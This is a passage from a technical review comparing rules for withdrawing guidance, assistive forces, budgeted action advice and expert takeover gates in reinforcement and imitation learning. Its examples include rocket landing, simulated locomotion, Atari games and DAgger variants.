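Here P is a moving average of the success rate, α is 1/1500, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The limit therefore falls while at least 30% of landings succeed, stays constant when fewer do, and never rises. Even a learner that always meets the condition needs 1,500 updates, or about 30 million simulated steps, to lose the guide completely.

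The simulated rocket starts about 2 kilometres up, falling at roughly 300 metres per second. It has to touch down within 5 metres of the target in each direction, at no more than 1 metre per second. The guide is a conventional controller that lands successfully in 8% of attempts. In three training runs per method, learners with the random and annealed guides improved similarly at first, but those with the random guide then levelled off while those with the annealed guide kept improving.

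The final policy landed successfully from 97.4% of a million starting conditions. It had gone through a second round of training, with the learner from the first round as its guide, so the annealing rule alone does not account for this success rate.

These results support removing the guide eventually, but not any particular way of timing the removal. Jiang, Yang and colleagues also propose lowering the limit along a preset ramp. The designer chooses the ramp's start and end after watching one training run with a constant limit. The researchers did not compare the ramp with the success trigger. They also left the staged guide out of their experiments because they considered it incompatible with on-policy learning, so they did not test their objection to it.

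### Learner-centred and environment-centred curricula

An earlier study, *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion* (Yu, Turk and Liu, 2018), did compare two withdrawal rules directly. It trained simulated characters to walk and run with the help of two forces at the pelvis. One kept the character from falling sideways, and the other pushed it towards its target speed. Each force has a strength setting that starts at 2,000, and a curriculum is a path from (2000, 2000) to (0, 0).

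In the learner-centred curriculum, the character's current skill determines the path:

1. Train with full assistance until the character succeeds, and record its average return, R (the total reward per attempt).
2. Search along five directions, each of which reduces the two forces in different proportions. In each direction, find the largest reduction at which the current policy still earns more than 60% of R.
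3. Adopt the result closest to zero assistance.
4. Train until the return recovers to 80% of R, then search again.
5. Once the remaining assistance is negligible, finish training without any.

The environment-centred curriculum follows a straight line to zero in predefined steps:

1. Train with forces that start each attempt at full strength and weaken by a set proportion every three seconds. Record the average return.
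2. After each update, check that the character keeps its balance for at least six seconds and earns more than 70% of the recorded return.
3. If it does, lower the whole range of strengths by one step, so that the new range overlaps with the old one.
4. Once the remaining assistance is negligible, finish training without any.

Both curricula adapt the timing of reductions to the learner. Even on the predefined path, the character has to pass a test before each reduction, so the path is not a fixed schedule. Only the learner-centred curriculum also adapts the size of each reduction and the balance between the two forces.

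Yu, Turk and Liu compared two curricula for reducing assistance, a predefined path and a learner-centred search, on a simplified two-legged character that walked at 1 metre per second and ran at 5. Both produced successful gaits, but the predefined path needed about half as much data. The learner-centred search can take a long, indirect route to zero assistance, and it needs test attempts at many levels of assistance. It requires less tuning, however, because the designer of a predefined path has to choose the steps and may make them too large for the learner. In this study, one arbitrary choice of steps also worked for a full humanoid, a four-legged character and a six-legged one.

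The result does not prove that adaptive steps are worse. On the predefined path, the character practised with several levels of assistance in every attempt, while the learner-centred curriculum used one level at a time. Yu, Turk and Liu think this variety keeps the policy from relying on one particular level, and the rocket study makes a similar case for overlap. A learner-centred curriculum with the same variety might have done as well. They compared the two on only one body, so the result might differ for other bodies.

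Some kinds of help are not safe to remove, even gradually. In another trial, Yu, Turk and Liu replaced the balancing force with a wall on each side of the character and slowly moved the walls apart. The character learned to lean on a wall, leaned further as the gap widened, and eventually fell.

### Two humanoid systems from 2026

Dong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FootQuery*, combine a competence trigger with a deadline. They train a humanoid robot to cross stairs, gaps and platforms using a depth camera. During training in simulation, a virtual spring holds up the pelvis and a torque keeps the robot upright. The rule sets limits on both:

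- **Reducing support.** The limits can drop to the next stage if the robot survives at least half of its last 32 episodes and needs little enough support. In 90% of episodes, its average demand for force and for torque has to be below 80% of the next limit.
- **Restoring support.** The limits can rise again if survival falls below 25%. Between 25% and 50%, they stay where they are.
- **Final withdrawal.** This begins when the limits reach the fourth stage, at 70 newtons and 25 newton-metres, or at step 72,000 if the robot has not got there by then. The limits can no longer rise.

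In the final withdrawal, the force limit falls from its current value F₀ according to

F = F₀(1 − p)^1.5,

where p is the elapsed fraction of a 168,000-step period. The torque limit follows the same curve. Starting from 70 newtons, the force limit is about 25 newtons halfway through and 9 after three quarters of the period. Assistance ends by step 240,000 at the latest, however often the robot falls.

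The rule measures demand before the limit cuts it off. Otherwise, the current limit would hide how much more support the robot needed.

Dong and colleagues tested the value of the assistance by removing it entirely. Without it, the robot succeeded on 98% of attempts at 15-centimetre stairs, compared with 93% for the full system. The full system did better on the hardest stairs, gaps and platforms, with success rates of 87%, 94% and 91%. During training, it also reached 50% success about 1,500 to 2,000 updates sooner, though its lead later shrank. Dong and colleagues give no trial counts or variation between training runs for these comparisons, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

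None of these tests isolates the effect of the withdrawal rule, so a robot trained with the same forces on a purely fixed schedule might have done as well. Dong and colleagues also do not report whether the trigger or the deadline started the final withdrawal.

*HuMBLE* sets no deadline for withdrawing assistance. In its first stage, a simulated humanoid learns to imitate recorded human movement while a force and a torque on its torso assist it. This idea comes from *ZEST* (2026), an earlier system for athletic robot control. A gain that always stays below 1 scales the assistance, so the humanoid has to do some of the work itself from the start.

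The gain depends on how closely the robot's joints follow the recording. At each moment, the method divides each joint's error by the standard deviation of that joint's position over the movement, then combines the results into one error, e. The score s is the average of exp(−e/10) over the episode, so perfect tracking gives s = 1. After each episode, a random draw weighted by s determines whether the gain rises or falls by a fixed step.

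The stated aim is to phase out the assistance as tracking improves, but the printed rule does the opposite, because it raises the gain with probability s. If the two directions are swapped to match the stated aim, the expected change in the gain is

(1 − s)Δ_up − sΔ_down,

where Δ_up and Δ_down are the sizes of the steps. The assistance then tends to fall only when s is above Δ_up/(Δ_up + Δ_down), which is 0.5 if the steps are equal.

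A robot can score above 0.5 while tracking poorly. If it has 25 joints and each is one standard deviation from its target, e is 5 and s is about 0.61. A robot frozen in the average pose of the movement would make errors of about this size. If the upward and downward steps were equal, its assistance could decline even though it was not following the movement. Making the upward steps larger would set a stricter standard.

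*HuMBLE* reports three experiments, on copying the first policy into a simpler one, the mix of tasks in later training, and the value of that later training. None tests the assistive force or the rule for removing it. Some remaining dependence on the force might do little damage here, because the assisted policy never controls a real robot. The simpler policy learns to copy it and then trains further.

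### What should adapt, and what should be a deadline

These systems make different parts of the withdrawal rule depend on the learner. The table describes *HuMBLE* according to its stated aim.

| Rule | What allows a reduction | Size of each reduction | Can help increase again? | Latest end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchendu and colleagues, shrinking guide | Test results close to the best so far | Preset | No | None |
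| Jiang, Yang and colleagues, success trigger | At least 30% success | Preset | No | None |
| Yu, Turk and Liu, learner-centred | 80% of the original return | Adaptive | No | None |
| Yu, Turk and Liu, environment-centred | Balance and 70% of the original return | Preset | No | None |
| Dong and colleagues | Survival and demand for support, then time alone | Preset | Until final withdrawal | Step 240,000 |
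| *HuMBLE* | A random draw weighted by tracking quality | Preset | Yes | None |

A competence trigger without a deadline may never end supervision. If a learner controlling a rocket reaches at most 25% success with its guide, a trigger set at 30% never fires. The same happens if the learner is good enough but the competence estimate is too low. A deadline limits how long supervision continues in either case. It doesn't help when the estimate is too high, because the trigger then removes supervision before the deadline.

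Only the measurement itself can protect against overestimates. Most of these rules measure only assisted performance, but the learner-centred curriculum tests the policy at a lower level of assistance before moving to that level. FootQuery's demand test serves a similar purpose by using ordinary training data to estimate whether the next limit would be enough. It requires no extra attempts, but it is less direct because the robot may move differently once the support has weakened.

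A deadline can also withdraw support too early. At step 72,000, FootQuery's support starts to fall even if the robot survives only a fifth of its episodes. Terrain difficulty adapts separately, so a struggling robot may still get easier ground but not more support.

Fast learners have the opposite problem. A robot that reaches the fourth stage at step 10,000 still receives some support until step 178,000, because only the start of the final withdrawal adapts. A designer could keep the deadline by treating the fixed curve as the slowest permitted pace, and let the limits fall faster while survival stays high.

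Simulation makes it practical to test these choices separately. Robots could train with identical forces and the same final curve, with withdrawal starting at a survival threshold, at a preset step, or at whichever came first. If the preset step did as well as the threshold across many training runs, the trigger would add little. A deadline that comes too early wastes only training time here, since a simulated fall damages nothing. Such a deadline is much harder to justify when the supervisor is there to prevent real harm.

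## Experiments with action advice under a budget

In action advising, a teacher with a limited budget of advice tells the learner which actions to take. Designers can weaken a force or a guide gradually, but a teacher either gives a piece of advice or withholds it. The budget eventually runs out under any rule, and the rule controls which situations receive the advice. This allows a fairly clean test of whether responding to the learner helps. Researchers give two learners the same amount of advice, one on a fixed schedule and the other according to some measure of need, and compare how fast they learn. The main experiments date from 2013 to 2022 and use small agents playing simple games.

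The usual schedule is early advising, which gives advice at every step from the start until the budget runs out. It is a strong baseline because a new learner knows least and has the most to gain from advice. Unbroken advice also leads the learner through long runs of correct moves to rewards it would rarely reach by chance. A rule that measures the learner's uncertainty is worth using only if it outperforms early advising.

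### Four ways to spend a budget

In Torrey and Taylor's experiments, the teacher had already learned the task. It held an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. This gives a measure of how much the choice of action matters in a state:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. Suppose a Pac-Man player at a junction can expect 900 more points by going left and 400 by going right, towards a ghost. The importance of that state is 500. In an empty corridor, where the two moves are worth 900 and 895, it is 5.

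They compared early advising with three other rules:

- Importance advising saves the advice for states in which I(s) reaches a threshold.
- Mistake correcting requires the learner to announce its next move. The teacher steps in only if the state is important and it would have moved differently.
- Predictive advising does the same without the announcement. After each episode, the teacher trains a classifier on the learner's recent moves and uses it to guess the next ones.

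Only mistake correcting and predictive advising adapt to the learner's ability. Importance advising depends on the state and the teacher's values, so it gives a beginner and an expert the same advice in the same state.

In Pac-Man, with an advice budget of 1,000, learners that used 16 simple features to describe the game levelled off at about 2,600 points, while those that used seven carefully designed features reached about 3,800. Torrey and Taylor averaged each learning curve over at least 30 learners and compared the areas under the curves.

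When teacher and learner used the same features and the same learning algorithm, early advising helped the 16-feature learners a great deal but made no significant difference to the seven-feature learners. Importance advising did slightly better than early advising for both groups, and mistake correcting did better still. Predictive advising also beat importance advising, although its classifier predicted only 79% to 86% of moves correctly.

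The best timing depended on the learner. For 16-feature learners, the most effective teachers gave most of their advice within ten episodes. For seven-feature learners with a seven-feature teacher, the best settings spread the advice over 20 episodes with importance advising, 60 with predictive advising and 100 with mistake correcting. A 16-feature teacher could help a seven-feature learner that would later outperform it, but only with predictive advising or mistake correcting, the two rules that responded to the learner's mistakes.

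In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The differences between rules were smaller here, with a budget of 100. Mistake correcting and importance advising tended to do slightly better. Predictive advising was no better than early advising in three of the four reported pairings of teacher and learner, because the classifier predicted only 44% to 59% of moves correctly, where chance would give 33%.

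The comparison is biased towards the rules with a threshold, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, while early advising has nothing to tune. A threshold of zero turns importance advising into early advising, so the best threshold found is unlikely to do much worse than early advising. The search may therefore explain part of importance advising's small lead. It is less likely to explain the results for mistake correcting, which clearly helped the seven-feature Pac-Man learners when early advising did not.

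The budget also leaves out the time the teacher spends watching. A teacher that spreads 1,000 corrections over 100 episodes of Pac-Man may have to follow up to 200,000 steps. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, objected that human teachers find constant monitoring tiring and do not always pay attention. They had the teacher and the learner jointly identify when advice should be given. This took less of the teacher's attention than rules that leave the choice to the teacher, with similar gains in learning. But a learner that has to ask for help must recognize when it needs it.

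### Asking when uncertain

Later researchers let the learner decide when to ask for advice, based on its uncertainty. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018), an early example, used two measures of uncertainty about action values and a threshold that changed during training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler design called Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP).

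An ordinary value network produces one estimate of Q for each action. RCMP gives the network several output layers, or heads, each with its own estimate. The heads start with different random weights, so at first they disagree. As they learn from experience, their estimates converge. The average variance across heads serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty:

μ(s) = (1/|A|) Σ var(Q₁(s, a), …, Q_h(s, a)),

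where h is the number of heads, |A| is the number of actions and the sum runs over them. If μ(s) is high, the learner asks and carries out the teacher's action. Otherwise it follows its usual policy, which relies on the average of the heads. The rule needs no access to the teacher's values, and the teacher does not have to watch.

The variance measures disagreement, which can be small even when the error is large. Suppose a learner has four heads and a choice between left and right. In both states below, the true value of left is 1.0 and of right is 0.2, and the learner asks for advice when μ is above 0.01.

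| State and action | Estimates of the four heads | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state, left | 0.10, 0.90, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.085 |
| New state, right | 0.30, 0.70, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.065 |
| Familiar state, left | 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00005 |
| Familiar state, right | 0.20, 0.21, 0.19, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00005 |

In the new state, μ is 0.075 and the learner asks for advice. In the familiar state, μ is 0.00005, so it goes right without asking. This could happen if, early in training, the learner went left many times and always fell into a pit further on, before it ever found the goal. All four heads learned from those failures and now give left similar values near zero. One piece of advice would send the learner left, but the rule does not request advice when μ is this low. The learner is also unlikely to correct the mistake alone, since it now seldom goes left.

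Da Silva and colleagues tested RCMP in a grid world and in the Atari game Pong. In both, it did better than importance advising, advice at random moments and no advice. *Providing Uncertainty-Based Advice for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), a short paper by the same four researchers, describes a Pong test with a budget of 10,000 and 20 repetitions. Every form of advice was better than none, but the RCMP learners stopped asking for advice very early in training and pulled ahead only after about 1.5 million steps.

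The rules that RCMP beat do not include early advising. RCMP also spent its advice near the start, so a comparison with early advising would show whether the uncertainty measure contributed anything. The Pong results therefore support taking advice early at least as much as taking it when the learner is uncertain.

### Six rules in the same games

*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* supplies the missing comparison by testing early advising against random, uncertainty-based and two novelty-based rules, with an unadvised learner as a baseline. The random rule flips a coin at every step to decide whether to ask for advice, until the budget runs out. The uncertainty-based rule divides the learner's uncertainty by a threshold and asks with the resulting probability. It estimates uncertainty using noise built into the network's weights instead of several heads.

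*Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) introduced state novelty as a signal for asking for advice. The method measures novelty with two neural networks that start with random weights. The target network stays fixed, while the predictor is trained to reproduce the target's output on the states that the learner trains on. The predictor's error is therefore large in unfamiliar states and shrinks with practice. In the experiments, three agents learned together without a fixed teacher, and each used its own error to decide both when to ask and whether it knew enough to answer. An agent that overestimated its knowledge could therefore go without help and mislead the others.

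The first test of the six learners was a 9-by-9 maze with pits, a single reward at the goal and a limit of 50 steps. With a budget of 5,000 pieces of advice over 100,000 training steps, every form of advice worked reasonably well except random advice, which was no better than no advice. The maze requires a long run of correct moves, and a learner that decides by coin flip at each step whether to take advice will take it ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

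The second test used five games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 1.5 million training steps and advice budgets of 50,000 and 250,000. The table gives the final scores for two of the games.

| Rule | Asterix, 50,000 | Asterix, 250,000 | Breakout, 50,000 | Breakout, 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 11.29 | 11.29 | 54.12 | 54.12 |
| Early | 23.74 | 22.16 | 59.81 | 67.17 |
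| Random | 15.98 | – | 86.78 | 99.81 |
| Uncertainty | 21.74 | – | 86.68 | 102.42 |
| State novelty | 24.26 | 23.69 | 92.12 | 89.04 |
| Advice novelty | 24.26 | 23.18 | 97.18 | 98.62 |

The two dashes replace figures that cannot be right. For Asterix with the larger budget, the published table lists the same score, 11.21, and the same standard deviation for random and uncertainty-based advice. That number is the unadvised learner's score in the paper's first version. Taken at face value, the printed row would suggest that a large budget ruined uncertainty-based advising on this game. The averages over all five games imply instead that uncertainty-based advice finished about 3% above early advising on Asterix and random advice about 16.5% below it.

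With the smaller budget, early advising beat uncertainty on Asterix by 2.0 points, or about two standard errors with eight learners per rule. On Breakout, uncertainty beat early advising by 45%, but random advice scored just as well. Random advice is given regardless of the learner's needs, so the Breakout result is evidence for spacing advice out, but it doesn't show that the moments chosen by uncertainty were better than random ones.

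Different patterns of advice may suit different games. The study suggests that in Asterix, as in the maze, the learner benefits from following the teacher for many steps in a row. In Breakout, the ball travels by itself after the paddle hits it, so a learner may gain more from trying different moves in the meantime than from repeated advice to wait. The rules led to very similar learning in Freeway and Space Invaders, while the two novelty-based rules finished highest on Seaquest.

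The researchers also had to tune the uncertainty and advice novelty thresholds separately for each MinAtar game. The best values differed across games by a factor of 25 for uncertainty and 50 for advice novelty. Early advising needed no tuning beyond its budget.

### Too much advice

An advice budget may be far larger than the learner needs. In the maze, a budget of 50,000 let the early-advised learner follow the teacher for the whole first half of training, and its performance collapsed. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* attributes the collapse to the learner having too little chance to act on its own policy and collect the experience it needed.

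The learner trains on a store of its latest 10,000 steps, so by step 50,000 every example in the store came from following the teacher. Such a learner corrects an inflated value for a bad move mainly by making the move and seeing what happens. If it never makes the move, the error remains and affects its choices whenever it has to act alone. Over-advising is therefore a form of late withdrawal, even when the teacher always gives good advice.

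The rules that respond to the learner worked better in the maze. With thresholds tuned for a budget of 5,000, they left much of the 50,000 budget unused. The uncertainty-based learner did slightly worse than before, while the one using advice novelty improved.

In MinAtar, the novelty-based rules lost much of this protection. When the budget rose from 50,000 to 250,000, final scores on Asterix changed little, but learning slowed. The area under the learning curve fell by 24% for early advising and 23% for each of the novelty rules. With the larger budget, the novelty rules used their advice much as early advising did. The uncertainty-based rule usually used its advice more slowly, and its Breakout score rose by 18%. None of the rules accounts for the remaining advice, so a designer who sets the budget too high has to rely on the threshold to stop requests.

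### The teacher that arrives late

An uncertainty-based rule can also make the learner stop requesting advice for the wrong reason. To test this, the researchers repeated the maze experiment with a teacher that became available only at step 25,000, a quarter of the way through training. In practice, a teacher might be late because a connection fails or a human joins partway through.

Learners without advice do badly in this maze, so by the time the teacher appears, many have settled on a poor policy. Their uncertainty and state novelty scores have still fallen, because both fall with practice, whether or not it leads to success. The uncertainty measure changes with whatever the learner experiences, and the novelty predictor trains on the same examples as the learner. By then, both scores are already below the level that triggers a request, so the learner doesn't ask for advice, even though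 the teacher knows the shortest path to the goal. The four-headed example showed the same problem in a single familiar state.

Advice novelty repairs the problem by changing what the predictor learns from:

1. In each state, measure the predictor's error, n.
2. Ask with probability n/η, or always if n is larger than the threshold η.
3. If the teacher answers, train the predictor on that one state. If the learner acts alone, leave the predictor unchanged.

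In the maze, η was 0.001. If the error at a junction is 0.004 when the teacher arrives, the learner always asks for advice there, however often it has passed the junction before. Once a few pieces of advice have reduced the error to 0.0003, it asks 30% of the time. Because the predictor trains on single states as they occur, it can partly forget old ones, and the learner then asks about them again. These repeat requests appear as occasional peaks in the record of advice taken.

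With this change, the learner made use of the late teacher, which it could fail to do when relying on uncertainty or state novelty. But advice novelty solves the problem by ignoring the learner's competence. It measures how much advice the learner has already received in similar states, so it is closer to a separate small budget for each part of the maze than to a competence estimate. A learner that had taught itself the task perfectly would still ask for advice in every state until the advice was no longer novel.

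Early advising avoids this problem because the learner asks for advice as soon as the teacher is available. The late-teacher test is therefore evidence against two particular estimates of need, but it does not show that adaptive rules are generally better than schedules. The test was also narrow, using one small maze and nine learners per rule, and it was not repeated in the MinAtar games. The problem is not specific to mazes, though, because any measure that falls with practice alone can make an incompetent learner look ready.

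### Reusing advice

A learner can also get more from a budget by reusing the teacher's advice. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021) gives the learner a second network, trained on the collected advice to imitate the teacher. The learner can consult this network after the budget runs out.

The imitation is reliable only in states similar to those the teacher advised on. To recognize these states, the method uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. It runs the imitation network 100 times on the same state, with different parts switched off each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. If they vary little, the learner may follow the imitated advice. It does so in about half of the episodes, and only at steps where it would otherwise have taken a random action.

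The experiments covered three Atari games, with three learners per method and a budget of 10,000 advised actions, all used through early advising. From this advice, the learner produced between 67,000 and 105,000 imitated actions, of which 54% to 85% matched what the teacher would have done. In Pong, the final score was −2.8 without advice, 6.7 with early advising and 13.4 when the learner also reused the advice. In Enduro, a driving game where only 54% of the imitated actions matched the teacher's, the final scores with and without reuse were close, but the area under the learning curve was 27% larger with reuse.

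The teacher stops advising after 10,000 steps, but a copy of it continues to influence the learner, so the designer must also choose when to end that influence. In this study, it ended on a fixed schedule because the share of random actions fell from 100% to 1% over the first 500,000 steps.

A second method, from *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021), extended both how the learner asked for advice and how it reused it. The learner asked when its imitation network was uncertain, so requests went to states unlike those already covered. An automatic rule replaced the hand-set uncertainty threshold, choosing a value so that 90% of the stored states for which the network gave the correct action counted as known. Reuse no longer depended on random exploration. The chance that an episode allowed reuse started at one half and fell to one tenth between steps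 500,000 and 2 million.

İlhan and colleagues tested these changes on five Atari games with a budget of 25,000, adding them one at a time. Here are the final scores in the three games where the methods differed most.

| Method | Pong | Q*bert | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1.0 | 3,155 | 4,496 |
| Early advising | 3.7 | 2,278 | 6,538 |
| Random advising | 11.5 | 2,529 | 5,033 |
| Early advising, original reuse | 9.4 | 2,435 | 8,054 |
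| The same, automatic threshold | 10.5 | 2,359 | 7,851 |
| The same, longer reuse | 11.2 | 3,764 | 8,083 |
| Asking when the imitation is uncertain | 11.8 | 3,814 | 8,614 |

The methods in the last two rows differ only in when they request advice, since both reuse it in the same way. Replacing early advising with uncertainty-based requests improved the final score by about 1% to 7% in these games and in Enduro, but did not improve it in Freeway. With only three learners per method, gains of this size are hard to distinguish from chance. Longer reuse raised the score by 60% in Q*bert but changed the final score by less than 8% elsewhere. The automatic threshold performed about as well as the hand-tuned one, which removes the practical objection that uncertainty-based rules need tuning by hand.

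### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sahir, Das and colleagues, 2022) combined the imitation's uncertainty, which shows where the learner lacks advice, with the learner's own uncertainty, which should show where it lacks skill. The learner asked the teacher for advice when it was uncertain, and reused advice when the imitation was confident. The team included researchers behind the 2013 teaching framework, RCMP and the earlier reuse methods, so they had good reason to expect an improvement.

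Sahir and colleagues measured the learner's uncertainty with a separate dropout network trained on the same data as the learner. To avoid tuning a threshold for each game, they let the learner ask for advice whenever its uncertainty exceeded the 70th percentile of recent values. The choice of estimator was still open, and Nuttall (2022) remarked that ensemble variance had rarely been compared with the alternatives.

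They trained ten learners per method on the five Atari games from the previous study. This table gives average scores over all of training, so both fast learning and a good final result raise them.

| Method | Enduro | Freeway | Pong | Q*bert | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 770 | 20.4 | −7.1 | 1,463 | 2,382 |
| Early advising | 819 | 21.9 | −3.6 | 780 | 3,740 |
| Random advising | 833 | 19.5 | −4.2 | 1,232 | 2,762 |
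| Learner's uncertainty | 820 | 21.4 | −4.1 | 874 | 3,739 |
| Imitation's uncertainty, with reuse | 832 | 23.4 | 1.7 | 1,163 | 4,006 |
| Both uncertainties, with reuse | 822 | 23.5 | 2.1 | 1,200 | 4,047 |

Sahir and colleagues wrote that they were surprised not to beat the earlier reuse method. The two methods with reuse did not differ significantly in any game. In Pong, the imitation networks trained on the two sets of advice also had similar accuracy.

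Comparing early advising with advising based on the learner's uncertainty tests the choice between schedules and triggers more directly, because neither method reuses advice and they differ mainly in when the learner asks. Their averages are within about 1.5 standard errors of each other in all five games, so there is no clear benefit from asking when uncertain. This evidence is stronger than what most of the earlier studies offer because it comes from ten learners per method.

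One possible reason is the percentile threshold. If a learner's uncertainty falls evenly in every state, about 30% of recent values still exceed the 70th percentile, so the learner keeps asking for advice at about the same rate. The rule picks out the most uncertain states but hardly responds to overall progress, so only the budget stops the advice.

In Q*bert, advice from a good teacher lowered learners' final scores unless they reused it. The teacher scored 3,705, while unadvised learners reached 2,679 by the end of training. Learners advised early finished at only 2,054. Asking for advice when uncertain recovered part of that loss, raising the final score to 2,307, but both groups were far behind the unadvised learners for most of the training. Learners that kept reusing the same advice also started slowly, but finished at about 3,500 to 3,650, well above the unadvised learners.

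## Tests of policies that decide when to ask for help

An agent can hand control to a supervisor until a difficulty has passed, instead of asking for one piece of advice. Most methods for deciding when to do this come from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions instead of maximizing a reward. Researchers in that field first used a preset schedule for the expert's share of control, and later replaced it with triggers, known as gates, that decide in each state who acts. More recent studies test such rules on trained agents that face unfamiliar tasks.

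### From a preset decay to a gate

The simplest form of imitation learning trains the learner only on states that the expert visits, so one mistake can take the learner to a state for which it has no example. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* how such mistakes compound. A learner that errs with probability ε in the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't compound.

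Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), also collects data while the learner is in control. In round i, the expert chooses a share β_i of the actions and the learner chooses the rest. The expert labels every state along the way with the action it would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the labels collected so far. A typical schedule is

β_i = p^(i−1),

which gives the expert full control in the first round and then shrinks its share by a constant factor. The theory requires only that the average of β_i over all rounds approaches zero.

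Ross and colleagues compared schedules in Super Mario Bros., using a planning program as the expert and stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. After 20 rounds, the learner travelled an average of 3,030 units with the best of nine decay rates, p = 0.5, and only slightly less, 2,980, when it was given full control after the first round. However, the learner given full control often got stuck against an obstacle in early rounds and collected many examples of the same spot. With p = 0.9, the learner improved much more slowly, and the expert still chose 14% of the actions in the last round.

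DAgger withdraws the expert's control but not the expert's work, because every state still needs a label. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that this exhausts a human expert, who also drives poorly when the car does not respond. Their method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold:

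(learner's angle − expert's angle)² > τ.

If the network predicts a larger difference, the expert drives and labels the state. Otherwise the learner drives and the expert does nothing.

In a racing simulator, the SafeDAgger learner drove the test tracks perfectly after three rounds, while a DAgger learner with the same number of labels improved more slowly. The expert's share of the driving fell from round to round, although the threshold τ never changed. A per-state trigger can therefore withdraw supervision gradually without a schedule, as long as its predictions are right. The comparison with DAgger is harder to interpret because SafeDAgger changes both who drives and which states receive labels, so its advantage might come entirely from labelling difficult states.

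A fixed limit on disagreement also ignores how much precision a state requires. A steering error that is harmless on an open road can be fatal beside a wall. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore added a measure of the learner's doubt. They trained several networks on the same data and let the learner act only if two conditions held:

- the squared difference between the networks' average action and the expert's action was at most τ;
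- the variance of the networks' actions was at most χ.

Menda and colleagues tested each condition alone on a simulated two-legged runner. For the same loss in the joint score of learner and expert, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the disagreement rule. Their pendulum experiment suggests this is because an untrained learner sometimes agrees with the expert by chance, even in dangerous states, and the disagreement rule then leaves it in control. The doubt rule kept the learner near states it had seen before. But they acknowledge that familiar states are not always safe, since some tasks require the expert to pass close to danger every time.

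Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, address this problem by estimating risk separately. Their robot asks for help if a state is novel, measured by disagreement among several networks, or if it is risky:

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q estimates the discounted chance that the robot will reach its goal after taking action a in state s. The human specifies how often the robot may ask, say at 1% of steps, and the method sets both thresholds so that about 1% of past states exceed each one. This spares the designer from tuning thresholds by hand but, as with the percentile threshold for action advice, requests need not become rarer as the robot improves.

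They tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. LazyDAgger, also in the table, is a version of SafeDAgger with a stricter condition for returning control. In HG-DAgger, a human watches constantly and decides when to take over. The table gives averages per successful training episode, followed by the number of successes in 100 tests without help.

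| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot actions | Unaided successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 88.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 102.1 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 97.1 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 70.0 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 104.2 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 60.0 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger trained the best robot, but the human chose about 42% of the actions in its training episodes, compared with 17% for HG-DAgger and 18% for SafeDAgger. All the methods trained for the same total number of steps, so ThriftyDAgger's robot had more demonstrations to copy. The extra demonstrations don't fully explain the result, though. In the version of ThriftyDAgger without novelty, the human chose 33% of the actions, almost twice the share with HG-DAgger, yet the robot succeeded less often than HG-DAgger's.

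### When to take over and when to hand back

A gate also needs a rule for returning control to the robot. With a single threshold, control can switch back and forth at almost every step when the robot's risk hovers around that level. ThriftyDAgger uses two thresholds. The robot asks for help when its risk is among the highest 1%, but takes over again only when the risk is below the median and its proposed action is close to the human's. The method can compare the two actions because the human is in control at that point.

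Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the human as

B = C(L + I),

where C is the number of interventions per episode, L is the time lost in switching, in steps, and I is the number of human actions per intervention. Applied to the table, the formula gives a burden of 3.89L + 19.8 for SafeDAgger and 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden if a switch costs more than about 8 steps. Against HG-DAgger the break-even point is about 38 steps, although this leaves out the effort of watching the robot all the time.

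They also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session and the participants found 33.0 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and the participants found 20.9 pairs. With SafeDAgger, the robots completed only 3.0 tasks and interrupted people 22.1 times per session, compared with 7.9 times with ThriftyDAgger.

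The moment of takeover also affects how much the learner gains from the help. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, argue that an early takeover fills the demonstration with behaviour the robot has already mastered, while a late one may miss the part it needs to learn. Their gate monitors a robot policy's internal features and asks for help when these differ too much from those in successful demonstrations. The expert then finishes the episode, and its first few actions determine how the threshold γ changes:

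γ ← γ exp(−βy).

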